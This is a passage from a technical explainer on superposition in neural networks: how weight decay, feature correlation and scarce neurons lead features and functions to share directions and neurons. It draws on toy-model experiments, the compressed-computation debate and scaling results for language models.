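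A more direct test uses the initial weights. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights are enough to distinguish incidental sharing from necessary sharing. They may not be, because two features that never occur together can form a pair for other reasons. But the theory also predicts that two features should form a pair if their largest initial weights are on the same neuron and have opposite signs, which a researcher can check if the initial weights were saved.

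The researcher can then reverse the sign of one of these two weights and train again with the same data in the same order. This turns the benign collision into a malign one, so at least one of the features should move to another neuron. If the same pair forms anyway, the initial collision was not responsible for it.

For pairs that come from initialisation, *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a repair that doesn't require retraining from the start. The researcher duplicates the shared neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, adds a little noise to the incoming weights, and trains for a few more steps, hoping that each copy will take over one feature. The winner-take-all dynamic suggests that this would work only about half the time in the toy model, because each feature would settle on whichever copy the noise favoured, and both features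 could settle on the same one. The researcher would then have to repeat the procedure with new noise.

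## Checking for correlated features and weight decay

If the same two features overlap in run after run, they may tend to occur together, since a chance collision at initialisation is unlikely to repeat so consistently. A network trained with weight decay can lower its total loss by storing correlated features along similar directions and leaving other dimensions unused. Correlation alone doesn't force features to overlap in a wide layer, because orthogonal directions of length 1 reconstruct every input perfectly.

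### A linear example with dimensions to spare

The extreme case is two features that always occur together with equal strength. If both are represented by the same vector of length 1/√2, the network reconstructs them as well as it would with two orthogonal vectors of length 1. But sharing a direction halves the total squared length from 2 to 1, so it gives a lower loss under weight decay, even in a layer with a thousand unused dimensions.

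A linear model shows what happens when the correlation is weaker. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. A layer with two or more dimensions stores them as h = Wx, and the model reads them back through the same weights. Training minimises

L = E‖x − WᵀWx‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

The sum and the difference of the features, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, are uncorrelated with each other and have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The best model treats them separately. If it reproduces a combination of variance μ with strength g, where 0 means dropped and 1 means perfect, that combination adds

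μ(1 − g)² + λg

to the loss. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on the weights needed for strength g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = 1 − λ/(2μ)

If μ is below λ/2, this is negative and the best choice is g = 0, so the network drops the combination. With λ = 0.2, the network drops the difference once 1 − ρ is below 0.1, which means a correlation above 0.9. Both features then have the same direction, and the layer uses one dimension however many it has. The table shows the best solution for λ = 0.2, with the highest R² that a linear decoder can reach for each feature:

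| ρ | Strength of sum | Strength of difference | Cosine between directions | Dᵢ | Best linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.975 |

As long as the layer still encodes the difference between the two features, a decoder with its own weights can recover both exactly. After the collapse, the layer encodes only their sum, and the best R² is (1 + ρ)/2, which is high because the features rarely differ much.

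The first row shows that weight decay without correlation shortens the directions but leaves them orthogonal. Without weight decay (λ = 0), both strengths are 1 for any ρ below 1. So overlap in this model requires both correlation and weight decay.

Sparse features collapse under much weaker penalties because they have less variance. An on-off feature that is active 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so λ = 0.002 has about the same effect on a pair of such features as λ = 0.2 has in the table.

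Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this result for models with separate encoder and decoder weights. Weight decay shrinks each principal component in the reconstruction and removes those with too little variance. It also makes the decoder the transpose of the encoder, so tying the weights in the example does not cause the collapse. Their penalty covers both sets of weights, so a given λ has twice the effect it has in the example.

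A ReLU also allows antipodal pairs, but weight decay does not favour them, because two opposite directions of length 1 have the same total squared length as two orthogonal ones. For positively correlated features, weight decay favours shorter directions at acute angles to each other, which look different from the pairs left by random initialisation.

### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested correlation by using one random draw to turn all the features in a set on or off together, while each feature's strength varied independently. The model stored correlated features orthogonally when it had room, placed them side by side when it had less, and merged them into their principal component when it had less still. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, preferably with negative dot products.

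One experiment represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, the pairs gradually merged. In a larger model with two correlated sets, the features within each set stayed nearly orthogonal, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Correlation thus encouraged separation, with features merging only when the model lacked room to keep them apart.

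Weight decay could produce the same merging even without a shortage of dimensions. If both members of such a pair are active with probability p, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their difference has variance p/12 and their sum has variance 7p/12 − p²/2. At p = 0.1, a linear model with biases drops the difference when the weight decay penalty λ is above about 0.017, but keeps the sum until λ reaches about 0.107. Any penalty between these values therefore merges the pair at any width.

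### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on data with real correlations. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each feature recorded whether a particular word appeared in them. The training set had about 1.6 million inputs.

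In these models, words on related subjects formed clusters of similar directions. The months of the year formed a circle. This matches the data, in which January shares more passages with February and December than with August. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, no two months were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

Overlap can help because interference from related words can add to a word's own signal. If a word's direction is short, its own contribution to the output is well below 1, but related words can supply the rest. For example, when "Christmas" appeared alone, its output was about 0.2. Words such as "December" raised it, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". When related words appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. However,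 the model reconstructs "Christmas" poorly in an unusual context.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members depended even more on context. The model barely reproduced them in isolation but reached an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages. In such a model, a connection from "December" to "Christmas" improves the output on most relevant inputs, so a researcher tracing circuits would be mistaken to treat it as just an interference weight.

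Scarce width and weight decay each contributed to the clusters. At width 200, the clusters were clear without weight decay. By width 800 they had weakened, and adding weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the weights. Giving n features separate directions of length 1 requires a total squared length of n, whereas reproducing only r principal components requires r. If a few components carry most of the variance, reproducing only those greatly reduces the weight decay penalty and adds little error.

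All these layers had far fewer dimensions than words, so the experiments don't show what weight decay does in a layer with dimensions to spare. The 12-feature experiment described earlier comes closer to that case. Its correlated features formed a circle when the layer had fewer than six dimensions, formed antipodal pairs when it had six to ten, and separated when it had 12. The linear calculation predicts that strong enough weight decay would restore the overlap, but Prieto and colleagues did not test this with 12 or more dimensions.

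### Low-rank arrangements in graph networks

A network can also leave dimensions unused without any weight decay. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) studied networks whose inputs are graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). Each layer updates a node's activations using those of its neighbours, and a pooling step then combines all the nodes into one vector.

In one experiment, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes had one of 16 types. The network had to identify every type that occurred on two adjacent nodes, so it had 16 classes to represent in a pooled vector with 16 dimensions. In some runs, the pooled vectors came to occupy all 16 dimensions. In others, they stayed in fewer dimensions than the number of classes the network had learned, sometimes far fewer, while accuracy remained high. New dimensions sometimes came into use briefly and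 then faded.

One of the two causes Pertl and colleagues identify is that a neuron's input can be negative for every graph. Its ReLU then always outputs zero, and the layer loses that dimension. A leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, made this much less common.

The other cause is that these networks train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the scores for absent classes become more negative. Suppose two class directions are exactly opposite, with a dot product of −1. Tilting one slightly into an unused dimension might change the dot product to −0.995, which raises the loss. Training then reverses the tilt unless the new dimension improves accuracy enough to make up for it. In the toy model, by contrast, the ReLU makes all negative readings equally good on inputs with one active feature, so nothing reverses the tilt.

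Another experiment used layers with 16 dimensions and only four features, which recorded whether a node belonged to a ring of three, four, five or six nodes. Pertl and colleagues trained each architecture with 250 random seeds and fitted linear probes to the node activations. In 41% to 88% of runs, depending on the architecture and the pooling method, at least one pair of probes had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. After pooling, this happened in 1% to 45% of runs.

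No node belonged to more than one ring, so co-occurrence does not explain why these features overlapped. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the network detects rings of similar size from many of the same short walks through the graph. Weight decay was only 0.00001, so it was probably not the main cause either. Probes can point in different directions from the features they detect, so this result is less direct evidence of overlap than a measurement of the feature directions would be.

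### One feature or two?

Whether a layer has spare dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose the data contain 12 properties in six pairs, and the members of each pair always occur together with equal strength. A layer with eight dimensions has two to spare if each pair is one feature, but is four short if each property is a separate feature.

If the two features in each pair always occur together, the training loss gives no reason to count 12 features, because no training input requires the network to tell the members of a pair apart. If they sometimes occur separately, the difference between them carries information, and it is more reasonable to count them as two features. In the linear model, the number of dimensions worth using is the number of principal components with variance above λ/2. For six pairs of unit-variance features with a correlation of 0.95 within each pair,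 that number is six with weight decay λ = 0.2 and 12 without weight decay.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) discusses the choice using foot length and body height. A network could describe its training data well by storing both as "size". But people can imagine a person's feet growing while their height stays the same, and a network that separates the two should work better on a population in which they are related differently. Separation also matters for fairness when one of the correlated properties, such as sex, should not affect a decision.

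They trained 4,260 image models, many of them on data with correlated properties. In one case, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. One unit mainly tracked the two properties changing together, and another tracked a smaller variation at right angles to this, much like the sum and difference in the linear example. After training, a few labels were enough to separate such properties, which would be impossible if the network had dropped the difference.

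Overlapping directions can also reflect a smaller set of numerical features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities. The network mostly relied on two features, the coordinates of each city. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. Someone who treats each city as a separate feature will instead find many overlapping directions. *Spectral Superposition* calls this kind of overlap structural, as opposed to incidental.

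Sparse autoencoders are an unreliable way to count features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an autoencoder with fewer learned directions than features can mix correlated features even if the features' underlying directions are orthogonal. In a toy example with two correlated features, an autoencoder with two learned directions separated them. But in the language model Gemma 2 2B, some mixing remained even with 65,536 learned directions.

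### Retraining without the penalty or the correlation

Before retraining, a researcher can compare each pair's dot product with how often the two features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines these in a measure called effective interference. For features with unit directions, the measure multiplies their dot product by the share of inputs on which both are active and by the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If both features always have strength 1 when active, a pair with a dot product of 0.3 that is active together on 5% of inputs scores 0.015. An antipodal pair, with a dot product of −1, scores −0.0001 if it is active together on 0.01% of inputs. Large positive scores suggest overlap related to correlation, although the sign alone doesn't show whether the overlap helps reconstruction.

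The main test is to set weight decay to zero and train again from the start, with the same data and random seed. Some optimisers apply weight decay by default, so the researcher should check the optimiser's settings as well as the loss. If weight decay merged the features, their directions should separate and the layer should use more dimensions. Halving the penalty is also informative because, in the linear example, it moves the point of collapse from a correlation of 0.9 to 0.95. Doubling the width should not affect merging caused by weight decay, but it would halve the average number of incidental pairs.

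Removing the penalty from a trained network is less reliable. If the network has completely dropped the difference between two features, the gradient in that direction is zero, and the difference can't return without some noise. Even a new run may need extra time, because gradient descent learns a combination of features at a rate proportional to its variance. At a correlation of 0.95, the difference has 1/39 of the variance of the sum, so it takes roughly 39 times as long to learn as the sum does.

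For networks with separate decoder weights, the number of dimensions in use is a better guide to whether features are still being merged than the angles between their directions. Kunin and colleagues point out that, without weight decay, any invertible transformation of the stored activations leaves a linear autoencoder's output unchanged if the decoder reverses it. Removing weight decay can therefore leave the directions at arbitrary angles, even though the network has stopped merging features.

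Weight decay may also change how a wide layer uses its neurons. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that very wide image classifiers trained with weight decay had groups of neurons that each captured nearly all the relevant features. Without weight decay, the final hidden layer did not divide into such groups. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found that stronger weight decay led to solutions with fewer principal components in the network's weights, but this doesn't show that features overlapped in its activations.

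The other test keeps weight decay and breaks the correlation. In a toy dataset, the researcher can shuffle one feature's values across inputs, which preserves how often and how strongly it is active. For text or images, the researcher can add examples that contain only one of the two features. The two features' directions should then separate, although weight decay will still shorten them and may remove rare features.

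If the features separate in both tests, correlation and weight decay together explain the overlap. If they separate only when the data change, the network may never have needed to distinguish them in the original data. If they overlap in both tests, the remaining explanations include permanently inactive neurons, a classification loss that favours opposite directions, and a computation that uses the same intermediate results for both features.

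## Counting neurons when a layer computes as well as stores

A layer can have more dimensions than it needs to store its features but too few neurons to compute with them. Storing 12 features without overlap takes 12 dimensions, but computing a new value from each one may take two neurons per feature, or 24 neurons. A layer of 20 neurons would then have eight more than storage requires but be four short for the computation. If its features share neurons, the cause may be this shortage, which counting only the stored features would not reveal.

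### Two neurons per feature

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that computes the absolute value of each input. Active features take values between −1 and 1, and the network has one layer of ReLU neurons with separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the network can use one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values, and add the two at the output. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this solution.

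The next experiment had 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the neurons computed absolute values for several features at once. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one feature. Many of the others had one large weight and a few small ones, so a single feature caused their strongest activations and unrelated features caused weaker ones.

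Elhage and colleagues traced how two features shared a neuron in one network. In their simplified example, the neuron reads features 1 and 2 with weights 2 and −1/2 and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct absolute value of 1 to output 1 but a false 4 to output 2. If feature 2 alone is active at −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to output 2 and a false 1/4 to output 1. Feature 1 therefore interferes with feature 2 much more than the reverse. Another neuron inhibits output 2 whenever feature 1 would cause the false signal, and the output ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The inhibiting connection isn't part of computing absolute values, but removing it would increase the loss.

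The number of neurons a function needs also depends on the architecture. If a skip connection carries the input past the layer unchanged, one neuron per feature is enough to compute |x|, because |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x. A second neuron can help even when the task is only to recover stored features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes networks in which two neurons dedicated to the same feature together separated probable signals from probable interference. Adding neurons made those networks more monosemantic but required more computation.

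### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with far more outputs than inputs. The n input features are each 0 or 1, with at most s of them active at once, and the layer has to make the AND of every pair readable. The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise, so a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). One neuron per pair takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 inputs.

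Their construction shares neurons in three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to each input at random, with probability r. Connections have weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its activation is then one less than the number of active inputs connected to it, or zero if there are none.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose three inputs are active. If both members of the pair are active, every neuron in the average has an activation of at least 1. A fraction r of these neurons also connect to the third active input, so the average is about 1 + r. If only one member of the pair is active, the other two active inputs produce a false reading of about 2r. If neither is active, the false reading is about 3r². With r = 0.05, the three readings are about 1.05, 0.1 and 0.007.

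A smaller r reduces the interference, but it also leaves fewer neurons to average over. With m neurons, about mr² of them connect to both members of a given pair. At r = 0.05, having ten such neurons per pair takes 4,000 neurons. For 100 inputs, that is only slightly fewer than the 4,950 needed to give each pair its own neuron. But 1,000 inputs have 499,500 pairs, and the same 4,000 neurons would give the same average error.

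Some pairs would still have much larger errors than the average, and ruling those out takes many more neurons. Hänni and colleagues set r = log²n/√m and prove that, for fixed s and large n, a width of order log⁸n/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value. If the inputs are already in superposition, the width is of order √n/ε², multiplied by powers of log n. Both widths grow much more slowly than the number of pairs.

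At ordinary sizes, however, the logarithms dominate. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1 and a leading constant of 1, the first formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the prescribed connection probability is 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the connections would not be sparse. The theorem is about very large networks and gives no useful estimate of how many neurons a small network needs.

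### ANDs in random layers

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases makes all the pairwise ANDs readable without any training. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, divide the neurons into those whose weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. Then subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. For weights with variance 1 and no other active features, the averages are:

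| Active features | Same signs | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active features add noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

A probe can therefore read thousands of ANDs from a layer that never learned to compute any of them. If every readable function counted as a feature, almost any wide layer would seem to hold more features than dimensions. The count should include only functions that the loss requires or that later layers use.

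### Sharing with a neuron available for every AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the same AND task to see which solution gradient descent finds. The network had 100 inputs, usually with three active at a time, followed by a layer of ReLU neurons and a trainable linear readout. Most inputs contain neither member of a given pair, so Newgas weighted the loss to give equal importance to pairs with zero, one and two active members. Training also included weight decay.

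The result was much denser than Hänni and colleagues' construction. Every neuron was connected to every input, and its weights took just two values. Typically, about three quarters were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Weights for the two inputs | Neither active | Only first | Only second | Both |
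|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which is the AND divided by four. The third active input adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. When ten or more inputs were active at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together, particularly if the layer had no more neurons than inputs.

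With 4,950 neurons, the layer could have computed each AND on a separate neuron without error, but Newgas reports that the shared circuit still formed. This is the clearest evidence that a computing layer can share neurons even when it has enough to avoid sharing.

One of the two reasons Newgas gives for the dense circuit is that its noise has a variance of order s²/m, which is lower than that of Hänni and colleagues' construction when inputs are sparse and m is large. But this cannot explain why training produced the shared circuit rather than dedicated neurons, which have no noise.

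Weight decay could be the other reason. In the shared circuit, each neuron's input weights serve thousands of outputs at once. By a rough calculation from Newgas's typical values, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, ignoring biases, is about 8,000 for the shared circuit and 14,000 for 4,950 dedicated neurons.

The starting weights may matter too. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. Since a random layer already makes the ANDs readable, training can remove much of the error without building separate circuits. Retraining without weight decay would help distinguish these explanations.

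The neurons here are mixed, since each responds to all 100 inputs, but as with the rotated features described earlier, this does not mean that the input directions overlap. Each neuron's positive and negative weights nearly cancel on average, so if the weights are placed at random, the input directions are almost orthogonal before the ReLU.

### Parameters as the scarce resource

A network can also run short of parameters. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many parameters an architecture needs so that, for every task in a large family, some setting of those parameters performs it. In one family, each task rearranges n features into a particular order, and in another, each task computes a particular ordered list of q pairwise ANDs. Both the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

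The basic lower bound on the number of neurons comes from counting parameter settings. Two tasks that require different outputs need different settings, and B bits allow at most 2ᴮ settings. There are n! ways to order n features, so the parameters need at least log₂(n!) bits, which grows as n log n. For 1,000 features this is about 8,500 bits. If the network has a single square weight matrix with eight bits per weight, it needs at least 33 neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors.

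For lists of q ANDs, the bound is of order q log q bits. A network with a fixed number of square matrices and fixed precision therefore needs at least √(q log q) neurons, up to a constant. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that gets close to this bound and makes no errors if few inputs are active. So m neurons can store exponentially many sparse features but can compute only about m²/log m outputs in tasks like these.

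This limit doesn't apply to the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which computes about n²/2 ANDs with roughly √n neurons, whereas √q would be closer to n. Their layer always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify a choice among tasks. The readout selects a particular AND, and it isn't part of the layer's width. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the two tasks. They add that whether the answers are approximate or exact cannot explain the difference, because rounding makes any reading with an error below 1/2 exact.

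| Task, for a fixed limit on active features | Readout | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Store which of n features are active | Approximate | log n |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of n separate inputs | Within ε | log⁸n/ε² is enough |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of n superposed inputs | Within ε | √n/ε² is enough, times powers of log n |
| Compute any ordered list of q ANDs | Exact after rounding | √(q log q) is necessary, √q log q is enough |

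### The dispute over compressed computation

These results concern which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Researchers have tried to determine what training finds by studying a small network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method of splitting a network's weights into components. The network receives 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A fixed random embedding gives every feature a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A skip connection carries the features to the output, so the network needs its 50 neurons only for the ReLU part. It therefore has ten times as many dimensions as features, but half as many neurons as ReLU functions to compute.

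If each neuron computed only one function, the 50 neurons could compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. The average squared error would then be 0.083 per active feature, because the error on an ignored function averages 1/6. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline and used several neurons for each function. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They were not sure it was computation in superposition, because they suspected it depended less on sparsity.

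Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly orthogonal, so the skip connection leaks a little of each feature into the other outputs. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling part of this leakage. The task is mathematically equivalent to training 50 neurons without a skip connection to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the entries of the matrix M, typically about 0.03 in size, are the corrections for the leaks.

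When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. With random matrices, increasing the typical size of the entries lowered the loss until that size reached about 0.03, and further increases raised the loss again.

The weights are further evidence of the same cause, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, though by less than trained weights did. Shi and colleagues caution that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, and the full mechanism remains unknown. Still, the advantage disappeared at M = 0, which is strong evidence that it did not come from computing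 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the skip connection and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). Each feature was active 2% of the time, so an average input had two active features. The network computed only half of the functions when trained with squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

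Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, suppose a network can have errors of 1 and 0 on two features, or 0.8 on both. The sum of squares is lower for the first option (1 compared with 1.28), but the sum of fourth powers is lower for the second (0.82 compared with 1).

To measure how evenly the errors were spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the per-feature errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error, but 0.028 to 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

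In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A feature's input weights were about 0.34 on its own neurons and −0.02 on the others. Each feature's set of neurons identified it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations to another's neurons, the second feature's output was the strongest in every pair they tested.

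They also rebuilt the network using only the pattern of connections and three numbers: an input weight for a feature's own neurons, an input weight for the other neurons, and a scale for the output weights. This simplified network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. A network that computed half of the functions exactly and ignored the rest had about 28 times the trained network's loss. The code resembles the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction, although it computes a different function.

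### Why squared error drops half of the functions

For inputs with one active feature, the result with squared error follows from a limit on matrix rank. Activate each of the 100 features in turn at strength 1, and write the network's outputs as the columns of a 100-by-100 matrix. A perfect network would produce the identity matrix. But each column is a weighted sum of the output weights of only 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank 50 at most. The total squared difference between such a matrix and the identity is at least 50. Computing 50 functions exactly and ignoring the other 50 achieves this minimum, so sharing neurons can't improve on it.

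The network trained on fourth powers does worse by this measure. Its outputs are about 81% of the correct values, because shrinking them reduces the leakage into the outputs of inactive features. For a matrix of rank 50 whose diagonal entries average 0.81, the total squared error is at least 81²/50 − 2 × 81 + 100, or about 69. Sharing replaces 50 large errors with thousands of small ones, which lowers the sum of fourth powers but raises the sum of squares.

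This argument assumes that the outputs are linear in the neurons' activations. The absolute-value network also has a ReLU at the output, which removes negative interference as it does in the toy autoencoder, so that network can share neurons when trained on squared error. Both networks have too few neurons for separate circuits, but whether sharing lowers the loss depends on the output function and the exponent in the loss.

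Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast in networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. They compared the interference remaining in each network's best linear readings with the theoretical minimum for its number of neurons and features. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error, but almost exactly at the minimum with fourth powers.

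Untrained random weights also came within 2% of the minimum, so low interference alone does not show that a network has learned a code. Training did bring a smaller benefit. Borobia and colleagues calculate that, at 400 neurons, a linear rule could detect any feature when up to ten are active at once in the network trained on fourth powers, compared with up to eight in the untrained network.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

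If neurons and parameters are separate resources, adding neurons might reduce mixing even when the number of weights stays the same. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by splitting each neuron into several smaller ones and dividing its incoming connections among them. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights unchanged.

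One task had 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four, which logicians call clauses. The correct answer was "yes" if all four inputs in at least one clause were true. Kong and colleagues compared an eight-neuron network with two versions in which they had split every neuron in two:

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Connections divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
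| Connections divided by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

Even a random division makes collisions between clauses less likely. Two clauses have eight inputs between them, and when a neuron is split at random, the chance that all eight end up on the same half is 1 in 128.

Kong and colleagues then varied the numbers of neurons and clauses and measured the mixing directly, using Scherlis and colleagues' measure of feature capacity. Splitting increased the total capacity of the clauses, and it made the neurons' weights less similar in all but one setting. Accuracy tended to improve most where these measures improved most. A control with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights as the split network, but without a strict division of the inputs, generally did worse, so the extra neurons did not fully explain the benefit. The benefit shrank as the original network became wider, unless the number of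 features also grew.

Kong and colleagues attribute the original network's errors to a lack of neurons. Yet eight neurons are enough for eight clauses if the inputs are 0 or 1. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of its clause's four inputs and a bias of −3 is active only when all four are 1. The network had room for a solution with one neuron per clause, but training did not find it. More neurons can make a good solution easier to find even when they aren't necessary.

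Whether dedicated neurons are worthwhile also depends on how much computation they require. In an ordinary layer, a neuron requires the same computation whether or not it is active, so dedicating one to a rare feature is wasteful. Elhage and colleagues point out that if inactive neurons required no computation, a network could split a shared neuron into dedicated ones without any extra computation, except on inputs where the features would have interfered. Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition because they run only some blocks of neurons for each input, so Elhage and colleagues expect them to have less superposition.

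### When training shares neurons

When a layer has too few neurons, training makes functions share them if the inputs are sparse and approximating many functions gives a lower loss than computing a few exactly. In these experiments, an output ReLU or an exponent above 2 was enough to favor sharing. Without either, the network dropped functions instead, so a layer can be too narrow for its task and still have no shared neurons.

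When there are enough neurons for separate circuits, sharing neurons cannot lower the error, because separate circuits already have none. The absolute-value network with six neurons separated its three features, but the networks of Newgas and of Kong and colleagues did not separate theirs. This suggests that their sharing came from weight decay or from the path that training took from its random starting weights.

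To find out which case applies, a researcher first has to list the functions that the output requires and count the neurons each would need on its own. Some functions require a neuron to mix inputs. An AND neuron has to respond to both of its inputs, so if every pair of 100 inputs has its own AND neuron, any two inputs have one neuron in common. A neuron therefore counts as shared only if it serves several unrelated functions.

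If the layer has fewer neurons than the separate solution needs, the researcher can widen it past that number and train again. If the sharing disappears, the shortage of neurons probably caused it. If the sharing persists, the next step is to retrain without weight decay.

If the neurons are still shared after that, the researcher can set the weights to the separate solution by hand and continue training with the original settings. If the weights stay there, the original network probably never reached that solution. If they drift back, something in the loss or regularisation favours sharing, and widening the layer further is unlikely to help.

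## Judging whether the toy results hold in larger trained networks

All these checks need a list of the features or functions that a layer handles. Nobody has such a list for a large vision or language model, so researchers have instead counted word pieces, the learned directions of sparse autoencoders, or the neurons themselves. How much superposition they find depends heavily on which of these they count.

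### Loss and width in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition explains why wider language models make better predictions. They trained the toy model on as many as 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and varied its width. They also controlled the amount of superposition by changing the optimiser's weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop rare features, while a reversed version, which pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, made it represent nearly all of them.

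When the network dropped features, its loss depended on how common those features were. Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps only the top m. The loss then falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). If α is 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

When the network represented all the features, the loss fell as 1/m for many different frequency distributions, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. The reason is geometric. If n unit vectors share m dimensions and n is larger than m, their average squared dot product is at least

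(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The lower bound on the squared dot products between features is close to 1/m when the number of features, n, is much larger than the layer width, m. Interference adds these squared dot products to the loss, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss from interference. The bound reaches zero at m = n, so the 1/m law applies when features far outnumber dimensions and does not apply to layers with spare dimensions.

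Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, as a feature. They took its direction from the output layer, which converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width removes about 47% of it, compared with 50% in the toy model.

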